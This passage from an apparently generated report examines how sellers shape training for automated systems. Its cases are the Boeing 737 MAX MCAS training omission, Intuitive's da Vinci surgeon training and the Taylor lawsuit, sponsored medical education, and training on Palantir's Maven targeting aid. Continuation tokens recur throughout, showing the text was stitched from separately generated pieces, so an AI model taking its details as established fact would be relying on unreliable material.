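| Boeing technical pilots who briefed the FAA on training | 15 November 2016, in a simulator |
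| FAA staff who set the training level | After the first crash, in October 2018 |
| Most MAX pilots | From 10 November 2018, when they first heard of MCAS |

Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS could do, but the employees responsible for training information found out by accident about eight months later. Even honest training staff at a vendor can therefore give a buyer an incomplete list of failure modes.

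According to the facts Boeing accepted, the two pilots were not honest after that day. When an FAA employee asked Forkner about the simulator flight, he did not mention what he had discovered. In November 2016 and again in January 2017, he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its report on the aircraft because, he said, it operated outside normal flight. That report determines what manufacturers must put in manuals and training materials. The FAA published it in July 2017 with a Level B requirement and no mention of MCAS, and estimated that pilots could finish the computer course in about two hours.

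No one can know whether the FAA would have required a simulator if it had been told about the change to MCAS. The committee writes only that the information "may have altered" the training staff's assessment. The agreement with prosecutors establishes that the change was relevant to the decision, but not what the FAA would have decided.

### Airlines that wanted more training

The FAA's requirement was a minimum, so airlines and foreign regulators could ask for more, and Boeing tried to dissuade them. In March 2017 Forkner wrote to a sales director that "Boeing will not allow that to happen" and that the company would confront any regulator who tried to require a simulator. In June he told an airline there was "absolutely no reason" for its pilots to use one, and questioned what a three-hour session would achieve.

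Lion Air was among the airlines considering a simulator that month, and Forkner called its staff "idiots" in a message to a colleague. The committee found that he talked one customer out of the idea. He later boasted that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

Three hours in a simulator might not have helped Lion Air's pilots. The airline did not know that MCAS existed, so it could not have asked for practice with an MCAS failure. A session of ordinary take-offs and landings could even have made crews more confident that the MAX was just like the NG. Boeing's simulators also had defects. In February 2018 one employee counted 180 discrepancy reports for the MAX simulator near London's Gatwick airport. Boeing later said that such problems arose early in service and that all the simulators now worked effectively.

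### The crashes

On 28 October 2018 the Lion Air aircraft with the faulty sensor flew from Denpasar to Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to disconnect the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported a problem to the engineers but did not mention the shaking control column or the cutout switches. As on *Gettysburg*, the people who had seen the fault did not tell the next crew what they needed to know. The next morning, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

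Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that directed crews to the runaway stabiliser checklist. The FAA issued an emergency order the next day. Both listed the symptoms of a false sensor reading, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to its customers on 10 November, after many had asked for information. In January 2019 it proposed Level A training on MCAS, which would have required pilots only to read about it.

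Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the FAA's order was clearly insufficient. It gave pilots a long list of possible symptoms without explaining how MCAS used the sensor, and it required no training on MCAS.

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did know about the software, according to Fortune (2024). When a false reading triggered it on 10 March 2019, they used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the stabiliser with its hand wheel, so they apparently reconnected the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX : Boeing condamné au civil* (2026) links to its earlier report that Ethiopian investigators had judged Boeing's training for MAX pilots "inadequate".

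In the spacecraft experiment, a warning did little for students who had never practised with a failure. The Ethiopian crew did better than those students. They recognised the problem and began the right procedure, but they had not practised what to do if the procedure became physically difficult to finish.

### Did an existing procedure cover the failure?

Boeing held that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure, according to Koenig and Krisher's Associated Press report, *Safety board*. The best evidence for this is the Denpasar flight, whose crew used the cutout switches and landed. But that crew had help from a third pilot, who did not have to fly the aircraft while working out what was wrong.

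Even when a procedure exists, crews may not start it in time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates accidents, examined this problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. According to the House committee's summary, the NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would need only four seconds to respond successfully, and had not allowed for the many simultaneous warnings they would face. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's finding that the combination of alerts did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately.

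Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and it interpreted the rules as not requiring it to. One slow response is not enough to estimate how often airline crews would fail, but it was a good reason to test some. Endsley added that a false MCAS activation gave pilots significantly different cues from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so even a crew that knew the checklist well could take too long to recognise that it applied.

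### Were the pilots to blame?

Both Boeing and the FAA emphasised the pilots' role after the crashes. The FAA's head of aviation safety called the Lion Air accident a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. The NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' actions, its chairman Robert Sumwalt explained, so it cannot settle the matter. But in December 2022, commenting on Ethiopia's final accident report, the board argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by managing the emergency properly under the procedures of the time, although it agreed that MCAS was part of the cause.

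Pilot error may therefore have contributed to at least one crash, but that does not excuse the training. Under FAA guidance, manufacturers should consider whether a crew can handle a failure without exceptional skill, and Sumwalt told Congress that a company selling aircraft worldwide has to make sure pilots worldwide know how to fly them. If Boeing believed that some customers had weaker pilots, it had a reason to offer them more training, but its chief technical pilot was arguing against that.

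In November 2018, American Airlines pilots challenged Boeing officials about MCAS relying on one sensor. An official answered that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system", meaning that the pilot was the backup if MCAS failed. By that account, training was as much a part of the aircraft's protection as a second sensor would have been, which makes Boeing's omission of MCAS from pilot training harder to defend.

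### What the acquittal means

Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud but failed to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal is a reason to be cautious about the agreement's account of his motives, to which he did not consent. It does not change what Boeing accepted about its own responsibility, or the fact that the manual left out MCAS.

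The same agreement contains facts that favour the defence. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA about MCAS's wider range, but they told the staff who judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly, not the separate group that sets the training. The FAA could have corrected the training decision without Forkner's help if the two groups had communicated better.

Investigators disagreed about how far up the company the blame extends. The Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The House committee saw Forkner's tactics as a response to an implied message from management. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

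The two conclusions are compatible. Managers set the Level B target and promised it to customers. In September 2016 Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in developing the Level B training. None of this amounts to an order to hide anything from the FAA. But Forkner had written in 2014 that if Boeing missed the target, the failure would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". An employee under that pressure has a motive to leave things out even if nobody tells them to.

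### The criminal case

Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing paid a fine of $243.6 million, the amount it estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The settlement totaled just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of people who died. Prosecutors agreed to drop the conspiracy charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Fortune (2024) reported that the deal included another $243.6 million fine, three years of probation, an independent monitor and at least $455 million of spending on compliance, quality and safety. Relatives of the victims objected to the deal. Boeing (2024) defended it in a court filing, arguing that a trial would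 be risky for both sides.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The following year, prosecutors reached a new agreement with Boeing that required no guilty plea, and asked the judge to dismiss the charge. He did so in November 2025, although he disagreed with the request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). The dismissal left Boeing without a criminal conviction for the deception it had admitted.

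Families have also sued Boeing for damages. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to relatives of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

### Changes to training and disclosure

In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again that November, it required simulator sessions in which pilots would practise handling an MCAS failure instead of only reading about one.

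The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the design and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must also make sure that flight manuals describe these systems and explain what to do if they fail. These rules would have covered MCAS, so a request to leave it out of the manual would have conflicted with the law. Even under these rules, Boeing's technical pilots could have reported the wider range of MCAS before November 2016 only if the engineers had told them about it.

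Boeing's technical pilots used to report to the business side of the company. They now report through the chief engineer and belong to the same organisation as the test pilots. This might help, since it should put them closer to the people who know about design changes and further from those responsible for sales, but the agreement that lists the change contains no evidence of how well it has worked.

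The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA. One, quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, was that safety assessments should consider how every possible cockpit alert affects pilots' recognition and response. Manufacturers would then have to reduce the danger from unexpected reactions through a combination of design, procedures and training.

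### What training could have prevented

Better training would have been most likely to help on the Lion Air aircraft. If the crew on the flight to Jakarta had learned about MCAS, the captain could have named it in his report, and engineers might have checked the sensor before the aircraft flew again. With the same training, the next crew might have recognised MCAS by its pattern of moving, pausing and moving again. Practice with several alarms sounding at once would also have given them a better chance of reaching the cutout switches in time.

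A description of MCAS would have added little to what the Ethiopian crew already knew. They needed simulator practice in controlling their speed and using the hand wheel before the forces on the stabiliser became too great. One session might not have been enough, since they would have had to remember it in the first minutes of a real emergency near the ground.

No course could have corrected the sensor, made the missing alert appear or stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly. Boeing repaired the alert and changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors, does not activate repeatedly and has less power over the aircraft.

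The difference matters most across a large fleet. Suppose that false readings would trigger the original MCAS on 20 flights over the aircraft's lifetime, and that half of the crews would recover. Ten aircraft would crash. Training that enabled 95% of crews to recover would reduce that to one, which is a huge improvement but still a crash that a second sensor could probably have prevented. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

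Pilots still needed training after the redesign. According to the New York Times, which the House committee quotes, Boeing changed its mind about simulator training after pilots did not use the right procedures to handle emergencies in tests the company ran while preparing the MAX to return to service.

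## How a seller's interests shape a course

Boeing's managers knew roughly what extra training might cost the company because of its $1 million-per-aircraft promise to Southwest. Few contracts make that cost so clear. But any company that sells an automated system and also writes the course has reasons to favour some lessons over others, and those reasons can affect the course even if nobody lies.

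### Where the interests diverge

An extra week of training for a class of 24 takes 120 working days away from the students' units. A buyer comparing two products sees that lost time at once, while the accidents the extra week might prevent are uncertain and perhaps years away. The vendor with the shorter course therefore has an advantage. A vendor that charges for training by the day has the opposite incentive, but it could fill the extra time with material whether or not it is useful.

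Lessons about faults can also hurt sales. Suppose one company teaches 20 ways its product can fail and a rival teaches five. A buyer may conclude that the rival's product is safer, when the rival may just have done less to look for faults.

Vendors also benefit when operators use a product often, because a buyer is more likely to renew a software licence that staff rely on every day. A course designed to encourage use will help operators who trust the system too little, but it will lead those who already trust it enough to trust it too much.

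Outsiders may not be able to correct any of this if the vendor owns the records of how the system fails. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor the proprietary AI systems it buys. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, because a rival could copy a design and an enemy could exploit disclosed weaknesses.

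Fear of lawsuits leads course writers to add more warnings, though not necessarily useful ones. A company that has told operators to verify every output can later blame an operator who didn't. The warning is easy to write and covers every failure, but operators can't learn from it when to be suspicious. Those who take it literally may reject good advice or check so much that the system saves them no time. Others will stop noticing it, and even a new warning of this kind had little effect in Peters and Scharlau's experiment.

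### When leaving out a lesson pays

A small example shows how these incentives can defeat a lesson that is well worth having. All its figures are invented for illustration.

A vendor is considering adding a module about a dangerous failure to its course. The longer course and the frank description of the failure would lower the system's sale price by $1.5 million. The module would also cut expected accident losses from $12 million to $2 million. The vendor bears 10% of those losses, and the buyer, the operators and other victims bear the rest.

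The module therefore saves the vendor $1 million in accident losses but lowers its price by $1.5 million, so the vendor is $500,000 better off leaving the module out. Everyone together is much worse off without it, because even if the whole $1.5 million reflects real costs, such as crew time, the module prevents more than six times as much in losses. If the vendor's share of the losses rises to 20%, the module saves the vendor $2 million, and the vendor gains $500,000 by teaching it. The vendor breaks even at a share of 15%.

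| Expected cost to the vendor | Vendor bears 10% of losses | Vendor bears 20% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Without the module | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| With the module | $1.7 million | $1.9 million |

Greater liability works only if the vendor has no cheaper way to escape it. Suppose that printing "verify every output" in the manual would shift half of the vendor's liability to the operator, reducing the vendor's share from 20% back to 10%. The vendor's expected cost would then be $1.2 million if it skipped the module, compared with $1.9 million if it taught the module and left out the sentence. The vendor would do best to print the sentence and skip the module, and there would be as many accidents as before.

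A well-informed buyer could fix the problem without any change in liability. If the buyer bore even half of the accident losses, the module would save it $5 million, so it should be willing to pay more for a system that included the module. The price falls in the example because the buyer notices the longer course and the fault, but not the accidents the module would prevent. A real vendor may not know those figures either. An expected loss of $10 million might mean a 1% chance of a billion-dollar disaster, which most managers would never see.

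### The case for letting the vendor teach

The engineers who built a system usually know best why it behaves as it does. They may also hear about faults from every customer, while a single unit sees only its own.

A vendor can also start teaching as soon as it releases an update. An independent school must first obtain the new version, learn it and rewrite the lessons. Meanwhile, crews operate software that differs from what they studied. Drug companies make a similar argument about medicine. *Framework for industry engagement and quality principles for industry-provided medical education* cites an estimate that about half of medical knowledge goes out of date within five years, and argues that the industry's experts can help doctors keep up.

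A vendor that teaches badly risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Boeing's 2021 settlement cost about ten times what the company estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

Vendors have expertise that outsiders lack when failure data is proprietary, but this helps the course only if the engineers share what they know with the instructors, which they did not do at Boeing. A vendor can also teach operators soon after an update, and for software that changes every few weeks, this advantage might outweigh a moderate bias in the lessons. However, it doesn't give the vendor any more reason to discuss faults or add training time.

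Reputation and lawsuits do give the vendor such a reason. They work best when accidents are public and investigators can trace them to the product, and less well when the evidence is classified or the operator gets the blame. They also encourage defensive warnings. Even in civil aviation, where accidents are very public, the threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation did not prevent Boeing's omission.

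None of these arguments addresses the vendor's interest in heavy use. Vendors defend heavy use separately, by arguing that operators need frequent practice to stay competent.

### How Intuitive trained surgeons

A case from medicine tests this analysis, because a lawsuit made public how one manufacturer trained its customers. Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci system, a robot that surgeons control from a console to operate through small incisions. The robot copies and scales the surgeon's hand movements but doesn't choose what to cut. Surgeons must judge which patients it suits and when they are ready to use it alone.

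The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the da Vinci surgical robot for sale in 2000, after twice asking its maker, Intuitive, how surgeons would learn to use it. Rabin writes in *Salesmen in the surgical suite*, a 2013 New York Times report, that the company described a 70-item exam and three days of hands-on training. By 2002, it had replaced these with a 10-question online quiz and one day of training. The FDA could not require the longer version because the law did not let it make training a condition of this type of clearance. Intuitive may have found that surgeons didn't need the other two days, but a company trying to reduce its customers' costs would have made the same change.

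Surgeons then had to perform two operations supervised by an experienced colleague, known as a proctor, before each hospital decided whether to let them operate alone, a process called credentialing. According to the majority opinion of Washington State's Supreme Court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), Harrison Medical Center accepted the company's minimum of two. Tacoma General Hospital required three and Swedish Medical Center four. Experts testified that surgeons did not gain "confidence" with the robot until they had done 150 to 250 procedures. No hospital could supervise that many for each surgeon, so much of the learning was bound to happen on patients, though hospitals could still choose how much of it to supervise.

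Intuitive's sales staff tried to influence that choice. In December 2009, a representative told a hospital in Billings that its requirement of five supervised operations was "on the high side" and could have "unintended consequences". Hospital officials replied that they would most likely reduce the number to three. In May 2011, a regional sales manager complained that surgeons in the area had done five robotic operations toward a goal of 36 by the end of June. He urged staff to get surgeons to switch upcoming cases to the robot and added, "Don't let proctoring or credentialing get in our way."

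Part of the sales team's pay depended on meeting a quarterly quota of operations. One sales director told staff to search surgeons' schedules for procedures they could bring forward, and another wanted them to challenge surgeons whenever they saw an operation done without the robot. The company's interest in heavy use gave it another reason to keep training short, because a surgeon waiting for a proctor could not add to the quota.

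An Intuitive spokeswoman told Rabin that hospitals alone decide who is qualified and that "we do not make recommendations", which is hard to reconcile with the Billings email. The emails came from lawyers for a patient's family, who had an incentive to pick the worst ones, so they don't establish how common such pressure was. In depositions, some sales representatives said that surgeons needed to use the robot often to maintain their skills. The expert testimony about 150 procedures makes this a serious argument, but it is a better argument for giving a few surgeons many cases each than for clearing every surgeon sooner.

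Intuitive's *Response to New York Times Coverage* (2023), written after another critical article, says the company trains surgeons in the technology but that regulations bar it from teaching the practice of medicine. Experienced surgeons lead its advanced courses, and to qualify they need a minimum number of cases, evidence of benefit to their patients, and a record of "significant and appropriate usage" of da Vinci. These requirements are sensible for a teacher, but they favour enthusiasts. A surgeon who tried the robot and went back to other methods would probably not qualify, though they might have the most to say about its limits.

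### *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*

Fred Taylor had his prostate removed at Harrison in September 2008. His surgeon, Scott Bildsten, had performed 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery and two with the robot under supervision. Taylor's was his first robotic operation without a proctor.

Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It also told them not to use the robot for this operation on patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or had previously had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such surgeries. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply head-down, although Intuitive warned that any other position was unsafe. During the operation Taylor's rectum was torn, and he suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had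 hastened his death.

Rabin reports that Bildsten said in a deposition that nobody had warned him against operating on a patient of Taylor's size. According to the Supreme Court, Intuitive advised against this in its training, and Bildsten knew Taylor "was not an optimal candidate". If so, the company had disclosed the relevant limits, and a more candid course might not have changed the surgeon's decision.

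Taylor's family settled with the surgeon and the hospital and went to trial against Intuitive. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, but the judge had not told jurors that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that this omission was an error and ordered a new trial. The Associated Press (2017) reported the vote as 6–3.

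Manufacturers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patients. Intuitive argued that its warning to Bildsten was enough for the hospital too. The majority disagreed, because a surgeon has no duty to pass the manufacturer's warnings on to the hospital, and the hospital needs them when deciding which surgeons to credential. Owens compared the robot to an airliner, whose maker would give the manual to the airline as well as the pilots.

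The court also held that a jury should judge the warnings under strict liability, meaning by whether they were adequate, not by whether the company had been careless. It did not decide that Intuitive's warnings were inadequate, or that the company had a duty to train surgeons, a claim the family had already dropped. It approved an instruction that let jurors consider whether Bildsten's own negligence cut off Intuitive's liability. A manufacturer can therefore still benefit from having warned an operator who ignored the warning.

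In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, Miller (2017) called the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. The state's hospital association had also supported Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. That is true in most cases, but Harrison could have protected Taylor without choosing his treatment. If it had known the manufacturer's guidelines, it could have barred newly trained surgeons from operating on patients outside them.

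### An independent curriculum, partly paid for by Intuitive

Surgeons have since built a course, Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS), that does not belong to the manufacturer. Sixty-six experts from surgical societies and other bodies agreed on the skills that surgeons need whichever robot they use. The course combines online teaching with seven practical tasks, such as tying knots and cutting with an extra robotic arm. Trainees repeat each task until they reach a standard set by experts, instead of stopping after a fixed number of hours.

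*Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum*, by Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues, reports a trial of FRS at 12 teaching centres in 2015 and 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 123 surgeons and trainees with little robotic experience to one of three versions of FRS, each on a different simulator, or to the training their centre already offered. At 11 of the 12 centres, that existing training used all or part of the curriculum from the vendor, Intuitive. The trial therefore came close to comparing an independent course with a vendor's, which none of the experiments on trust and automation did.

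The 99 people who finished then performed five tasks with a da Vinci robot on bird tissue, while raters who did not know each person's group counted errors. All four groups cut their times by 32% to 40% and their errors by 47% to 55%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, even though the test closely resembled the tasks the FRS groups had practised.

Satava and colleagues nevertheless concluded from a second analysis that FRS produced better performance. By chance and through dropouts, the comparison group included ten fully qualified surgeons, against three or four in each FRS group, and these surgeons had performed better at the start. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, some FRS trainees did better than the comparison group. For example, residents (surgeons in basic training) and fellows (surgeons in specialist training) who had practised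 on a physical model made fewer errors. But the data include only four fellows in the physical-model group and two in the comparison group, far too few to rely on.

The main result does not prove that the courses are equally good either. The researchers had planned for only a 50% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one an earlier study found between experts and novices.

Intuitive and the US Department of Defense paid for the four conferences where FRS was developed, and Intuitive also paid for the trial. Satava and colleagues write that the company took no part in developing the curriculum or designing the trial, although their appendix lists Intuitive among the organisations at the conferences. There is no obvious sign that the money shaped their conclusion, since they recommended that training programmes adopt FRS.

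The trial also tested vendor training where the vendor's interests conflict least with the surgeon's. Intuitive benefits when surgeons handle its robot skilfully, so it has good reason to teach knot-tying well. It has less reason to teach them when not to use the robot. The trial did not measure whether participants learned this, or how they performed in real operations.

FRS is still not a complete alternative to the manufacturer's training. The Institute for Surgical Excellence handed it over to SAGES, a society of American surgeons, in July 2025 (*Robotic Surgery*). SAGES's *Minutes Robotics Committee* (2025), from that March, shows that FRS costs more than the equivalent course in conventional keyhole surgery. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons tells da Vinci learners to begin with Intuitive's online modules and quiz (*Preclinical Component*). Stanford Surgery expects every resident to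 qualify for an Intuitive certificate by the end of their fourth year (*General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum*).

Even the independent course can depend on the manufacturer's equipment. In *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks*, Deravi, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked five expert surgeons to set target scores on Intuitive's simulator. The experts scored zero in four of their ten attempts at tying knots. The virtual thread kept slipping off the instrument, and some experts resorted to techniques that suited the simulator better than a real operation. Trainees who practise for a high score on the simulator could learn the same habits. SAGES is considering which tasks to redesign before it formally introduces the course.

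### When drug companies pay for the lesson

There is more direct evidence from medicine on whether a seller's involvement in teaching changes what people do afterwards. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review, found two studies of industry-funded courses for practising doctors. One tracked prescriptions for two drugs before and after the maker invited doctors to all-expenses-paid seminars at a resort. Prescriptions for both rose significantly within a few months.

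The other study compared doctors who never attended sponsored courses with those who did. Those who never attended prescribed more generics (83% of prescriptions, against 76%) and spent less per patient on branded drugs whose patents had expired. The reviewers judged this study at high risk of bias. Doctors who distrust drug companies might also both avoid their courses and prefer generics.

*Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital*, a German guideline, cites increases of 5.5% to 18.7% in prescriptions for a sponsor's drugs after courses the sponsor funded. The guideline recommends that hospitals organise and pay for such courses themselves.

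This is evidence that sponsored teaching increases reliance on the sponsor's product, as the seller's interest in heavy use would predict. It is weaker evidence that the teaching makes reliance less justified. A new drug may be better than the old one, in which case doctors should prescribe it more. That defence hardly applies to the branded drugs with expired patents, since generic versions contain the same active ingredient. The resort study also can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the free holiday, and an air-defence crew on a vendor's course usually gets no such gift.

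### Keeping the funder away from the content

American medicine has responded by letting companies pay for courses but not control them. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits organisations that teach practising doctors and other health workers. ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) requires the accredited organisation to decide how to spend a company's money, choose the teachers and evaluate the course without the company's involvement, and to tell students who paid. Teachers must declare any financial ties to such companies from the previous two years, and no one may market products in the same room within 30 minutes of a lesson.

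The strictest rule bars people who own or work for a company that makes or sells healthcare products from planning or teaching accredited courses related to its business. ACCME's *Case Scenarios* (2025) explains that this is because they have a legal duty to act in the company's interests. Disclosure does not remove that conflict.

ACCME's exception for technicians lets a device maker's employees teach the safe and proper use of the device, as long as they do not recommend whether or when to use it. The course keeps the vendor's expertise, but someone else teaches whether and when to use the device, where the vendor's interest in heavy use matters most.

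The separation has gaps. In one scenario that ACCME approves, 12 employees of an ultrasound company help students practise on manikins, while the course director explains when doctors should and should not use the device. The director is a consultant to the company and sits on its board. ACCME allows this because the director is not an owner or employee, so the organisers can disclose the conflict and take steps to limit it.

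The gap is larger for software, because ACCME lists software developers and electronic health records companies among the organisations it can accredit. A company whose records system includes a decision aid might therefore be able to run an accredited course on the aid, although the ban on promoting products would still apply. ACCME could refuse accreditation if it decided that the company's main business was selling products for use on patients.

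An army could not copy the technician exception unchanged. A person can learn to hold an ultrasound probe without learning to decide whether a patient needs a scan, but deciding when to rely on an automated weapon is a large part of operating it. Vendor staff who avoided that subject could teach little beyond the controls. It would be more workable for vendor staff to explain every known failure and the conditions that cause it, and for instructors with no stake in sales to teach crews when to override the system.

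## Who teaches, and for how long: Maven and other military AI

Vendor staff, government agencies and serving soldiers all teach people to use military AI, sometimes on the same system. The best publicly documented example is the Maven Smart System, a decision aid for finding and striking targets. Palantir, an American data company, develops it for the US armed forces and NATO.

The number of people who need training on Maven has grown quickly. A five-year contract in 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five US commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Poland signed its own contract that November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland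 picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

### What Maven does and what its users must check

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to sort through drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main company involved. The software now combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

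When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in an image, a yellow box appears around it. An analyst is responsible for checking the label. A user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result. Language models also summarise documents and suggest courses of action.

Maven's users therefore rely on it for several jobs, which can go wrong in different ways:

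| Function | What the user sees | What the user has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | A labelled box around an object | Whether the label is right, and whether the model works well in this weather |
| Target records | A site with a stored classification | How old the information is, and whether the site has changed |
| Strike options | Aircraft or weapons ranked by time, distance and fuel | Whether the positions and limits are current |
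| Language model | A summary or a suggested plan | Whether the sources support it, and what it leaves out |

The students in the spacecraft experiment improved only at handling the kind of failure they had practised. Similarly, an analyst who is good at spotting mislabelled vehicles may still accept an old target record. A proper course on Maven would need exercises on all four kinds of failure.

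Users can learn little from Maven's published performance figures about how often to expect errors. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) gives the best-known figure: in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since then and concludes that it can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the CSIS figures are for speed and staffing, and neither CSIS nor Probasco gives the share of labels that were correct.

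Speed also limits how much operators can check. Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped Maven would help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 people, with one person per decision, would have 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to check a clear picture of a tank, but it is unlikely to be enough to find out whether a building's use has changed since someone last classified it.

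### Learning beside the developers

The 18th Airborne Corps learned to use Maven while companies were still building it. Its soldiers used new versions in exercises, told developers what went wrong, and received changes in a 90-day cycle. At least 21 companies took part. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

During this work, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved the algorithm. This is the strongest case for having vendor staff close to operators, because the soldiers found a specific weakness through experience and both groups had a reason to fix it.

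It also depended on the soldiers having repeated practice, being able to see when the algorithm was wrong, and having a developer to ask. Most of the 100,000 users don't have those conditions. Someone who first opens Maven at a headquarters in another climate needs a course or an on-screen warning to learn what the corps found out for itself. Probasco does not report whether anyone added the weather problem to later training.

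### The Marines: access first, training second

The Marine Corps bought a Maven licence in August 2025. Its announcement, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025), emphasised speed. The service had signed the contract within five months of its units' request, and its commandant said the system would support faster decisions.

The official notice that followed, U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), is more informative about training. Marines could learn the system in several ways:

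- Short online videos and briefings gave new users an initial orientation.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the government's satellite-imagery agency, offered an online introduction to the part of Maven it worked on.
- Field service representatives helped train the largest units. Contractors often fill such posts, but the notice does not name these representatives' employer.
- Units could request a visit from a mobile training team from NGA "and/or Palantir", or go to NGA's headquarters.

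The notice shows that Palantir staff were available to teach Marines, but it doesn't include the number they taught. It also shows that NGA, a government agency with no commercial interest in Maven, was available as an alternative. But NGA had helped develop Maven, so its instructors might share some of the reluctance to dwell on faults that Army officials showed with Patriot.

Under this notice, Marines could get an account without finishing a course. They registered with NGA and asked for access, and someone reviewed the request. The main training hub was inside Maven, so they could open it only after they got access. Individual units may have set stricter rules.

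By October 2026 the licence covered every Marine command, including the reserves, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. About 5,500 Marines used the system in one month that summer. The service encouraged each command to appoint someone to lead its use of Maven and pointed users to training materials on a secure website.

The public record is vague about who writes and owns those materials. Semper Admin's *SI and Data Management Training*, an online guide for Marines that uses "SI" to mean AI, says "Palantir training" is inside Maven. This could mean that the company wrote the lessons, or only that they cover its software. Terrill describes Maven as government-owned, but owning a platform doesn't necessarily include the right to rewrite a vendor's course. The MADIS training contract gave the government that right. The Maven notices have no comparable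 terms, though the contract itself may.

### NATO's training in Stavanger

NATO began using its own version of Maven in 2025. That August, more than 100 people attended training at its Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which runs the alliance's largest exercises. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes two versions of the course, one for general users and one for developers.

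The article identifies only one instructor, a captain from SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, which also sponsored the event. It describes Palantir's developers in a different role, helping SHAPE's Maven team and NATO staff prepare scenarios for an exercise called STEADFAST DUEL. Palantir staff may also have taught, but the article does not report it.

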